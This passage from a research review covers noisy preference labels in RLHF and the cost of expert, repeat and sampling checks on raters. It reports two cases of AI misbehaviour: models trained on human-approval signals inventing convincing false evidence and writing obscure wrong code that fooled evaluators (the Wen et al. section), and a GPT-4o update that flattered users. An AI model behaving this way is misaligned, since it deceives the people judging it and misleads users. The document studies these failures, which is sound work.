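Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise and concluded that the rate of noise matters, not the type. But all three were random error. None pushed the model consistently towards longer or more flattering answers, so the conclusion doesn't extend to systematic error.

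The researchers also tried some remedies. A stronger drift penalty generally didn't help, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made results worse. Discarding pairs with close scores helped when the errors were concentrated among such pairs, even though it removed over half of the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, because those errors are just as common among clear-cut pairs. The researchers judged closeness with the same large model that defined the correct labels, and a developer has no such model. That may help explain why OpenAI's summarization team, which had to rely on its raters' own confidence, found that filtering made its reward model worse.

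Two papers from 2026 repeat the experiment with reward models. *Aligning to Illusions* randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset. With 10% swapped, the reward model's accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank much faster. For DeBERTa, the gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and for the larger Gemma-2-2B, it halved at about 33%. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of these gaps, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss the damage.

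With half the labels swapped, the data contain no information about which answer is better, yet the scores still rose with answer length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels, though the paper uses different correlation measures for the two. Random labels can't teach a model to prefer long answers, so the preference must have come from somewhere else, such as the model's earlier training, and the labels no longer provided any signal to outweigh it.

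*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on corrupted versions of HelpSteer2. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% in every condition except fully random labels. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and on the harder chat questions. A developer who can check only some labels should probably start with the labels for reasoning and harder chat, although the safety questions may just be easier.

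### Flips that follow a pattern

Experiments that inject noise into labels measure the effect of the added errors, not of the errors raters have already made. Gao and colleagues took their correct labels from a large model that had itself learned from human labels. If most raters had wrongly preferred summaries that copied sentences from the post, the model would have learned that preference, and the labels in the "0% noise" condition would have contained the same mistake.

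Real errors also cluster on certain prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. It estimates that 39% of the preferences in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, well above the 25% that Yeh and colleagues considered highly unreliable. Both figures probably include differences in taste as well as errors.

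Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated errors that depend on the item. They built a formula that assigned each pair a probability of being flipped, based on features such as the length of the answers, and flipped every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. They tuned the formula to flip between 10% and 40% of the labels and trained Pythia-1B, a small model, with ordinary DPO. The win rate is against the same model before preference training, with another language model as judge:

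| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH Golden: accuracy | HH Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On HH Golden, a dataset from Anthropic in which the chosen and rejected answers differ greatly, flipping 10% of the labels made a model that had usually won lose most of the time. The model still picked the better of two answers 93.5% of the time, so accuracy was again a poor indicator of the damage. On UltraFeedback, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate by only seven points, and the win rate was higher with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%. This odd result suggests that win rates vary a good deal between training runs.

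Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse on HH Golden to overfitting, because the chosen and rejected answers are so easy to tell apart. Since every flip followed a pattern, the experiment can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the number of flips. But it makes a single rule, such as "10% noise means a ten-point drop", look implausible.

Their own method trains a small second model to predict which labels are flipped. It kept the win rate on HH Golden at 88.9% with 10% of labels flipped and at 78.6% with 40% flipped. However, the test favoured the method, because the simulated flips depended strongly on the average length of the two answers, and the researchers gave the second model that average length. A developer doesn't know in advance what causes real raters to make mistakes.

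People can also falsify labels deliberately. Because they can choose which ones to falsify, they may do more harm than the same number of random errors.

### Training on judgments that can't detect mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied systematic error without flipping any labels. They trained models on signals that were derived from human judgment or imitated it, then tested whether people could still spot the models' mistakes. In one task, QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems.

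For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They lacked enough human verdicts on programs, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. These limits applied only to the final evaluation, not to the judgments used in training. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how much more often they approved the models' answers, and how often they approved wrong ones:

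| Training signal | Rise in approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Wrong programs became more tangled and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on the true answers, correctness rose, and the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

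Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model received only the beginning of each passage and that neither reward model received any of it. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the beginning alone. Under these conditions, the best way to earn a high score was to argue well for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

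Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from the full passages. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, though they found that the programming model had also received incomplete descriptions for roughly a third of the problems. The original paper's first author told them that withholding the passage was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information.

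The rise in false approvals is therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training. Yet the reward model in the flawed setup, which scored arguments about a story it hadn't seen, was much like a non-expert comparing two pieces of legal advice without reading the cases. When the reward model could see the story in the rerun, the same source of preferences produced a more accurate model. This supports giving raters the means to check facts, though the evidence comes from one setting in which no human judged the results.

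### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Training on user feedback contributed to this behaviour.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the clicks probably amplified the shift towards flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

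Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they didn't identify flattery as the reason. OpenAI trusted the users over the experts. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let doubts like the testers' block a release even when the numbers look good.

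This case is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that users' approval can mislead a developer, because it involved a real product. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no comparison with a model trained without the clicks. The case also shows that expert checking protects users only if the developer acts on experts' warnings, even those the experts can't yet quantify.

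### Estimating who is reliable

A developer who has collected several labels for each item can try to remove errors by comparing them. The simplest method is a majority vote, which counts every rater equally, so two careless raters can outvote a careful one. It also produces the same label whether the vote was three to two or unanimous.

Expectation-maximization is a statistical method that also estimates how reliable each rater is. Dawid and Skene applied it to observers' errors in 1979. It alternates between two steps: estimating the true labels from the raters' reliability, and estimating the raters' reliability from the true labels. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cal judge the same 100 pairs. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Cal are right 60% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The developer knows none of this and sees only how they voted:

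| Vote | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right, after one round |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 | 0.98 |
| Ana and Cal against Ben | 24 | 0.82 |
| Ana and Ben against Cal | 24 | 0.82 |
| Ben and Cal against Ana | 18 | 0.69 |

The method needs a starting guess, so the developer first assumes that the majority is always right. Ana voted with the majority on 82 pairs, which gives her a reliability of 0.82. Ben and Cal each did so on 76, which gives them each 0.76.

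When Ben and Cal outvote Ana on a pair, the majority is right if Ana made a mistake and the other two didn't, which has a probability of 0.18 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.104. Ana is right if the other two both made mistakes, which has a probability of 0.82 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.047. The chance that the majority is right is therefore 0.104/(0.104 + 0.047) = 0.69. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

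To finish the round, the developer sets each rater's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct. For Ana, this is (34 × 0.98 + 48 × 0.82 + 18 × 0.31)/100 = 0.78. For Ben and Cal, it is 0.70. All three estimates have fallen, but Ana's lead has grown from 6 points to almost 9. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at the true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The method then uses Ana's label on the 18 pairs where she disagreed with both Ben and Cal, and about 14 of those labels are right. Overall, it gets 90% of the labels right, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

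### Two recent correction methods

Most preference datasets have only one label per item, which leaves nothing to compare. The method that Cao and colleagues developed, RE-PO, gets round this by treating the language model's own prediction as a second opinion. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability p of being better, and the rater has reliability q, the probability that the label is correct is

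w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Suppose q = 0.9. If the model gives the chosen answer a 20% chance of being better, w is 0.69, and training still favours that answer, but less strongly. If the model gives it only a 5% chance, w is 0.32, and training favours the rejected answer. The method updates both the model and its estimate of each rater's reliability throughout training.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the older approach of comparing several raters' labels. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates how often each rater answers A, B or "tie" when the correct answer is A, B or a tie. It drops pairs it classifies as ties and gives disputed pairs less weight. If five equally reliable raters split three to two, the pair gets about 58% of the weight of a unanimous one.

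Both papers used AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges a model's answers against those of a reference model. The table gives some of the win rates, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model being trained with the starting model.

| Correction | Training data | Model and method | Without correction | With correction |
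|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral-7B, DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | Llama-3-8B, DPO | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Llama-3-8B, DPO | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Llama-3-8B, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% |

The results on MultiPref are the most relevant to quality control, because that dataset identifies its 227 human raters. The UltraFeedback-based data do not show who made each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one imaginary rater.

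RE-PO's largest gain, seven points for Mistral, is partly due to careful tuning. The gain was between 1.6 and 4.9 points with other starting values for reliability or other speeds of updating it. In a few cases, RE-PO did worse than label smoothing, a much simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain.

The gains from RGPO are uneven too. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with DPO on MultiPref, the win rate rose by about one point on AlpacaEval 2 and fell by about one on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts. The large improvement for SimPO on HelpSteer2 was mostly a recovery from a failed training run. Without the length adjustment, the corrected model won 25.6% of comparisons, compared with 12.3% for the uncorrected model and 31.6% for Llama before any of this training.

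It is also unclear how much of RGPO's benefit comes from identifying reliable raters. On MultiPref, the method classified 29% of pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally, so it trained on clearer examples. Huang and colleagues found that removing the pairs on which raters felt least confident helped less, which suggests that dropping doubtful pairs doesn't fully explain the benefit.

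HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the record in place of the rater's identity. They argue that ratings in different positions follow different patterns. But NVIDIA added extra ratings only when the first three disagreed widely. If the records keep that order, the later positions indicate disputed answers rather than particular raters, and a position's "reliability" mainly measures how hard its items were to rate.

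Another weakness of the reliability score is that it averages a rater's accuracy over the three possible truths (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie). A rater who always identifies the better answer but never declares a tie gets 1, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.67. The average score on MultiPref was 0.65, so a score in that range does not prove careless work, and a developer should not dismiss a rater because of it.

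### When most raters share the error

Expectation-maximization worked for Ana, Ben and Cal because their mistakes were independent. Suppose instead that Ben and Cal always choose the longer answer, which is the better one in 60 of the 100 pairs. They are still right 60% of the time, and Ana 90%, but Ben and Cal now agree on every pair, so they always form the majority.

The developer again starts by assuming the majority is right, which gives Ben and Cal a reliability of 1. Ana chooses the longer answer in 54 of the 60 pairs where it is better and 4 of the 40 where it is worse, so she gets 0.58. With these scores, the method assigns a probability of 1 to Ben and Cal's choice on every pair, and further rounds change nothing. It ranks Ana, the best rater, last and keeps all 40 wrong labels.

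RE-PO can fail in a similar way, because the language model may make the same mistake as the raters. If both prefer a fluent but false answer, the method will discount the label of the one rater who chose correctly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat incorrect labels as reliable. Their proof that the method finds each rater's true reliability assumes that the model's predictions already match the true preferences. In a test with artificial noise, the method's reliability estimates stayed close to the correct values, but the noise was random and GPT-4o's labels served as the ground truth.

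The benchmark results can't rule out this kind of failure either, because a language model scored the outputs. A model that had learned its raters' shared mistakes would lose points only where the scoring model detected those mistakes.

The developer can't tell from the votes alone whether Ben and Cal agree because they are right or because they use the same shortcut, so someone has to find out which answers are better. Ana disagrees with the other two on 42 pairs and is right about 36 of them, so an expert who checked ten of these would typically side with her on eight or nine. If Ana also preferred longer answers, there would be no disagreement to investigate, and the developer would discover the error only if an expert checked some of the pairs everyone agreed on.

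## Calculations of how many labels an expert must check

The number of pairs an expert must check depends on whether the developer wants to judge a single label, a rater or a whole dataset. A single label is the simplest case.

### Accept, reject or verify

Suppose that a contribution, such as a preference label or a corrected answer, is bad with probability q. A good contribution is worth V to the developer, a bad one does damage L, and an expert can find out which it is, without error, at a cost of k. The developer has three options:

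| Option | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | (1 − q)V − qL |
| Reject unchecked | 0 |
| Verify, and accept only if good | (1 − q)V − k |

Verifying is better than accepting without a check when qL is greater than k, because the expected damage it prevents exceeds its cost. It is better than rejecting without a check when (1 − q)V is greater than k, because the expected value of the good work it saves exceeds its cost. If either condition fails, the developer should accept or reject without checking.

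With V = 1, L = 4 and k = 0.5, the first condition holds when q is above 0.125 and the second when q is below 0.5. A developer who couldn't check would accept contributions up to q = 0.2, where accepting and rejecting both have an expected payoff of 0. Checking is most valuable at that point, raising the expected payoff from 0 to 0.3. If k were above 0.8, checking wouldn't be worthwhile at any q.

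When q is below 0.2, the developer would accept every contribution without checking, so a check can help only by catching bad ones. Above 0.2, it can help only by saving good ones that would have been rejected. The same split appears in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), an economic model in which people can accept a claim, reject it or pay to inspect it.

Experts make mistakes, which narrows the range of cases in which checking is worthwhile. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025) derives the limits for a check that sometimes approves bad work. Suppose the expert approves 90% of good contributions and 20% of bad ones, and the developer accepts whatever is more likely to be good than bad. The expert's verdict can then change the decision only if the contribution's initial chance of being good was between 18% and 89%, so outside that range even a free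 check is useless.

In the example with V = 1 and L = 4, suppose the expert is right 77% of the time, the rough estimate for specialists judging pairs of answers to GPQA questions. At q = 0.2, following the expert's advice is worth 0.8 × 0.77 − 0.2 × 0.23 × 4 = 0.43, which is less than the cost of 0.5, so the developer should never ask this expert.

A developer can reverse a wrong preference label instead of discarding it, which is not true of most contributions. Verification by a perfect expert therefore always yields V − k, and in the example it is better than accepting labels unchecked once q exceeds 0.1. This works only when one answer is really better, not when the choice is a matter of taste.

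The developer must also estimate L, which is harder than estimating q. A systematic error does much more damage than a random one, so a suspected systematic error may justify a check even when q is small.

For ordinary labels, though, checking one at a time is almost never worth the cost. If an expert's check costs as much as forty labels, the second condition requires a good label to be worth more than forty times its price. Expert checks can more easily be worth their cost if the developer also learns something from each one about the unchecked labels, usually by using it to judge the rater.

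### How often a careful rater agrees with an expert

Liu and colleagues calculate what a developer can learn by comparing a rater's labels with an expert's. Under the commitment model, the rater picks answer A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of careful raters who prefer A. The expert picks A with probability p_e.

The two agree if both pick A or both pick B. If they judge independently, the probability of this is

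[1/2 + η(p − 1/2)] · p_e + [1/2 − η(p − 1/2)] · (1 − p_e) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2).

Writing c for 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2) turns the right-hand side into (1 + cη)/2. Averaged over all the pairs, the expected agreement rate is

(1 + c̄η)/2,

where c̄ is the average of c. It depends on how clear the pairs are and on whether careful raters and the expert lean the same way:

| Careful raters who prefer A | Chance that the expert prefers A | c |
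|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.81 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.36 |
| 50% | any | 0 |
| 30% | 100% | −0.4 |

When careful raters split evenly, c is 0 and the expert's label can't be used to measure a rater's effort. In the last row, most careful raters believe something false, so c is negative and a rater who pays more attention agrees with the expert less often. Mixing such pairs with ordinary ones lowers a dataset's c̄, because the negative values cancel some of the positive ones.

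A developer using the formula needs to know c̄ from another source, because the agreement rate gives only the product c̄η. This product is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which is also Cohen's kappa when chance agreement is one half. It was about 0.26 for Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. The crowdworkers could have been paying full attention to pairs with a c̄ of 0.26, or guessing about three times out of four on perfectly clear pairs.

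A rough value of c̄ can be estimated by having two people whose level of care is known judge the same pairs. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of summaries, which corresponds to a c̄ of 0.46 if none of them guessed. For the two experts in the *Chatbot Arena* paper, the same calculation gives 0.8 on the contests with Llama and 0.58 on those with GPT-3.5. These figures are for experts compared with each other. The value for non-experts compared with an expert would probably be lower, since even careful non-experts make mistakes of their own.

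### From agreement to an estimate of commitment

If the expert agrees with the rater on a share Ā of n labels, solving the formula for η gives the estimate (2Ā − 1)/c̄. The standard error of Ā is at most 1/(2√n), the value for n fair coin flips, so the standard error of the estimate is at most 1/(c̄√n). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many checks.

With 100 checks and c̄ = 0.5, an estimate of η = 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.36. The true value could be as low as 0.44 or as high as 1, which would mean the rater is fully committed.

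Liu and colleagues prove that no other way of using the agreement record can beat this rate in the worst case. This is because a rater who always guesses and one whose commitment is 1/(c̄√n) have expected agreement rates that differ by 1/(2√n). That difference is only one standard error, so n checks are often too few to distinguish the two raters. The same argument holds whatever the sign of c̄, and the general rate is 1/(|c̄|√n).

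A worked example gives a better sense of the numbers. Suppose a developer wants to keep raters with η = 0.95 and retrain those with η = 0.8, and will accept a 5% chance of error in each direction. Under the usual normal approximation, the required number of checks is

n = [1.645 × (s₀ + s₁) / (P₁ − P₀)]²,

where P₀ and P₁ are the two expected agreement rates and each s is √(P(1 − P)). The last column assumes that a check takes the expert half an hour:

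| c̄ | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Agreement at η = 0.95 | Checks needed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.0% | 73.8% | about 1,550 | 775 |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 92.8% | about 220 | 110 |
| 1 | 90.0% | 97.5% | about 100 | 50 |

At c̄ = 0.5, the developer would pass a rater who agreed with the expert on at least about 1,115 of 1,550 labels. The careful rater would agree on 1,143 on average, and the less careful one on 1,085. Raising c̄ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the number of checks by a factor of more than 15. The wider gap between the two raters' agreement rates accounts for a factor of four. The rest arises because a rate close to 100% varies much less from sample to sample than one near 70%.

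Larger differences in commitment take far fewer checks to detect. At c̄ = 0.5, about 180 checks can distinguish a rater with η = 0.5 from one with η = 0.95, and about 42 can expose one who guesses every time. A developer can therefore use experts to catch spammers, but probably can't afford enough checks to rank decent raters by diligence.

The developer can also reduce the number of checks by having the expert skip pairs that are matters of taste. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have an obvious answer (c = 1) and the other half are purely matters of taste (c = 0). The average c is 0.5, which would require 1,550 checks. The expert's labels on the taste half add only noise, so if the expert sets those pairs aside, 100 checks on the obvious pairs are enough. The expert would need to look at only about 200 pairs to find them.

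This is the reasoning behind gold questions, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using a reward model to choose suitable ones. The saving depends on η being the same for every pair. An annotator who concentrates on easy pairs and gives up on hard ones would look better than they are.

### Bounds for four preference datasets

Testing agreement is only one way to use an expert. To find out whether any method could get by with few checks, Liu and colleagues derive a limit that applies to every possible test. A test can make two errors, passing a careless rater or failing a careful one, and the probabilities of the two add up to at least

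½ · e^(−nD).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the two raters' labels can be told apart on an average pair. The limit is optimistic because it assumes the test uses the exact value of p for every pair, which no expert knows.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on how clear the pairs are. Suppose all pairs are equally clear, and the developer wants to distinguish η = 0.8 from full commitment while keeping the sum of the two error probabilities to 10%. The lower limit is 27 checks if 95% of careful raters agree on each pair, about 150 if 80% agree, and over 1,900 if only 60% agree.

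Liu and colleagues applied the limit to four public preference datasets, assuming the careful rater is fully committed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, reducing the errors to what they call a reasonable level takes 100 to 500 checks, because the two answers in most pairs are close in quality. Skywork's dataset requires far fewer because one answer in a pair is usually clearly better. More checks are needed if the target commitment is 0.98 or 0.96 instead of 1, and these lower targets are probably more realistic for people who do this work all day.

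They conclude that routine monitoring by experts is infeasible. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company assesses everyone weekly, an expert has to check a few hundred labels for each rater.

The direction of this conclusion is convincing, but the numbers depend on where the values of p came from. None of the datasets records what share of careful people would prefer each answer, so the researchers had to substitute something:

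- For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, they used the predictions of reward models, adjusted to match how often the recorded labels favoured each answer.
- For HelpSteer, they averaged human scores on five qualities, two of which are complexity and verbosity, so a longer answer counts as a better one.
- For UltraFeedback, they used scores from GPT-4.

The adjustment for the first two probably makes the pairs look less clear than they are, because it fits the model to labels affected by the original raters' carelessness, which pulls every probability towards one half. Suppose 95% of careful raters prefer answer A, but the original raters had a commitment of 0.8. Only 86% of their labels would favour A, and a researcher who took that as p would calculate a limit of 84 checks instead of 27. The UltraFeedback figure, by contrast, is based on how far apart GPT-4 judges two answers to be, and people might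 find the same pairs clearer or less clear.

Weekly assessment is also a demanding standard, and a developer who keeps raters for months can spread the checks over that time if their diligence doesn't change much. The accept, reject or verify rule can be used to estimate roughly how long a rater has to stay. If a check costs as much as forty labels, 220 checks cost as much as 8,800 labels. If each good label also brings the developer a surplus equal to its price, the rater must supply at least 8,800 more good labels to justify the cost of the assessment, which takes almost nine weeks at 1,000 a week. Checking is not worthwhile for a crowdworker who judges ten items and leaves.

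### Checking a dataset instead of its raters

A developer who only needs to know whether a delivery of labels is good enough can check far fewer, because one sample covers every annotator's work. The sample also doesn't have to grow with the dataset. For items with right and wrong answers, an error rate of 10% found in 200 checks has a margin of error of about four percentage points, whether the dataset contains 10,000 labels or a million.

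Few researchers report an error rate for their labels, and most who do check too few labels for the precision they claim. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of many kinds of published datasets, found that only 18% of the publications with human labels reported an error rate. Of the 80 error rates it examined, 64 came from checking a subset. The median sample was 200 items, and almost all the estimates had margins of error too wide to be reliable. An expert would have to check about 3,500 labels to reduce the margin of error in the example above to one percentage point.

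Many buyers don't need a precise estimate of the error rate. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection. The buyer decides in advance how many errors to tolerate in a sample of a given size, and rejects the delivery if the expert finds more. For example, about 130 checks are enough to tell a delivery with 10% wrong labels from one with 20%, with a 5% chance of rejecting the better delivery and a 5% chance of accepting the worse one. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can cut the required sample by up to half compared with estimating the error rate, with the same statistical guarantees.

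A developer can use such a test to decide whether to reject a vendor's delivery, but not to identify the raters responsible for the errors. If a tenth of the raters guess on every item and the others are always right, only 5% of the labels are wrong, and the delivery passes. The method also needs labels that are right or wrong, so it doesn't suit matters of taste.

### Asking the same rater twice

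Liu and colleagues recommend self-consistency checks, in which the rater judges some items twice, as the main alternative to experts. Because these checks compare the rater's judgments only with each other, differences in taste between people don't matter.

In their model, a rater who guessed gives the same label again half the time. A careful rater does so with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) is the chance that the rater has no settled view of the pair and in effect picks at random the second time. The probability that the two labels match is

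η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

This is the same formula as for the expert, with 1 − δ in place of c̄. The estimation error therefore shrinks as 1/((1 − δ)√n), and repeats need fewer samples than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄. With δ = 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues use as their benchmark, distinguishing η = 0.8 from η = 0.95 takes about 120 repeated items, compared with 1,550 expert checks at c̄ = 0.5. Each repeat also requires only one extra label.

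Simulations on two of the datasets gave similar results. A simple self-consistency test often had a lower error than the theoretical minimum for expert checks, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close. This is possible because the minimum applies to tests that use one label per item, and the self-consistency test uses a second label on the same item.

The formula assumes that care depends on the item, so a rater who labels an item carefully the first time does so again. But a tired or distracted rater may attend to an item on one occasion and guess on the other. If attention on each occasion is independent, the labels match more often than chance only when the rater attended both times, which has probability η². The match rate is then 1/2 + η²(1 − δ)/2.

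A rater with η = 0.4 and settled tastes would then repeat only 58% of their labels, instead of 70%. If the second formula were true and a developer used the first, they would estimate η as 0.64 for a rater whose true η was 0.8. They would still rank raters in the right order, but might dismiss some who met the standard.

### How settled careful raters are

The case for repeats depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues don't measure δ, but they argue that it should be small because a fully committed rater ought to be consistent over time. They test their results about pay with values of δ up to 0.20.

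One recent measurement is much less favourable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked earlier. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences so unreliable that they tested their models only on the strong ones.

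If all ten participants were fully committed, a match rate of 68% means that δ was 0.64 and 1 − δ was 0.36. Expert checks with c̄ = 0.5 would then need fewer samples than repeats. Distinguishing η = 0.8 from η = 0.95 would take over 3,300 repeated items, more than three weeks' work for a rater who does 1,000 a week. If instead δ was 0.02, the participants were guessing on more than 60% of the pairs. Both explanations fit the match rate, just as different combinations of η and c̄ can fit the same rate of agreement with an expert.

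The experiment is too small to settle the value of δ. With 75 comparisons, the true match rate could easily be anywhere between 57% and 79%, and the uncertainty is greater because each participant made several of the comparisons. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so in some of the 24 mismatches they may have no longer had a preference, instead of reversing it. But other conditions favoured consistency, because participants were judging answers to questions they had really asked and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially.

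A weak preference can also look like carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that a rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, which may be worth training on. If asked twice, that rater would give the same label only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A developer who assumed δ = 0 would conclude that the rater had paid attention to a quarter of the items.

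The developer can reduce this problem by repeating only pairs on which the rater expressed a strong preference, or by first measuring δ with people known to be careful. Comparing sample sizes alone also understates the advantage of repeats, because expert checks cost more than labels. The number of samples grows roughly with 1/(1 − δ)² for repeats and 1/c̄² for expert checks, so if an expert's check costs forty times as much as a label, repeats are cheaper as long as 1 − δ is more than about a sixth of c̄. At that ratio, even the 3,300 repeats cost only as much as about 85 expert checks.

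### Raters who pass without judging well

Self-consistency checks miss systematic error, so the formula assigns full commitment to a rater who always picks the longer answer, believes a common falsehood or misreads the instructions. More repeats only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Repeating items can easily expose only one kind of fixed rule, which is choosing by position. A rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer will make the same choice both times if the item is repeated unchanged. If the developer swaps the two answers the second time, that rater will choose the opposite answer on every repeated item. A rater who follows a rule about length or tone will still pass, as will one who pastes both answers into a chatbot, provided the chatbot usually picks the same answer.

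Memory also inflates the developer's estimate. Suppose a rater recognises a share m of the items on which they guessed and repeats the earlier guess. If the rater's tastes don't change and they take care on the same items both times, the estimate is η + (1 − η)m. For a rater with η = 0.4 who recognises half of the guessed items, the estimate is 0.7. Leaving more time between the two showings reduces m, but it also gives the rater's opinions more time to change, which raises δ. A gap of a few days may be a sensible compromise, although nobody has measured both effects on preference labels.

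Raters who know about the repeats have a further reason to use a simple rule, because it guarantees a match and saves effort. The problem is more serious if pay depends on the match rate, as Liu and colleagues propose.

An expert can catch many of the raters who go undetected when given repeated pairs, often with few checks. Suppose the expert checks pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and the longer answer is the better one in 60% of them. A rater who always picks the longer answer will agree with the expert 60% of the time, while a rater with η = 0.95 will agree 97.5% of the time. If the developer checks ten pairs and accepts only raters who agree with the expert on at least nine, the chance of accepting the first rater and the chance of rejecting the second are each below 5%.

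The expert's result is also easy to misread on its own. At c̄ = 1, an agreement rate of 60% corresponds to a commitment of 0.2, as if the rater had guessed on four items out of five. But if the rater gives nearly all the same labels a second time, they are probably not guessing. The developer should then look for a shortcut, a misunderstanding of the instructions or a gap in the rater's knowledge. The expert can help by recording why each rejected label was wrong. A rater who misunderstood the instructions may need only a clearer explanation, while one who lacks the knowledge should probably judge something else.

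## Game-theoretic models of raters who respond to checks

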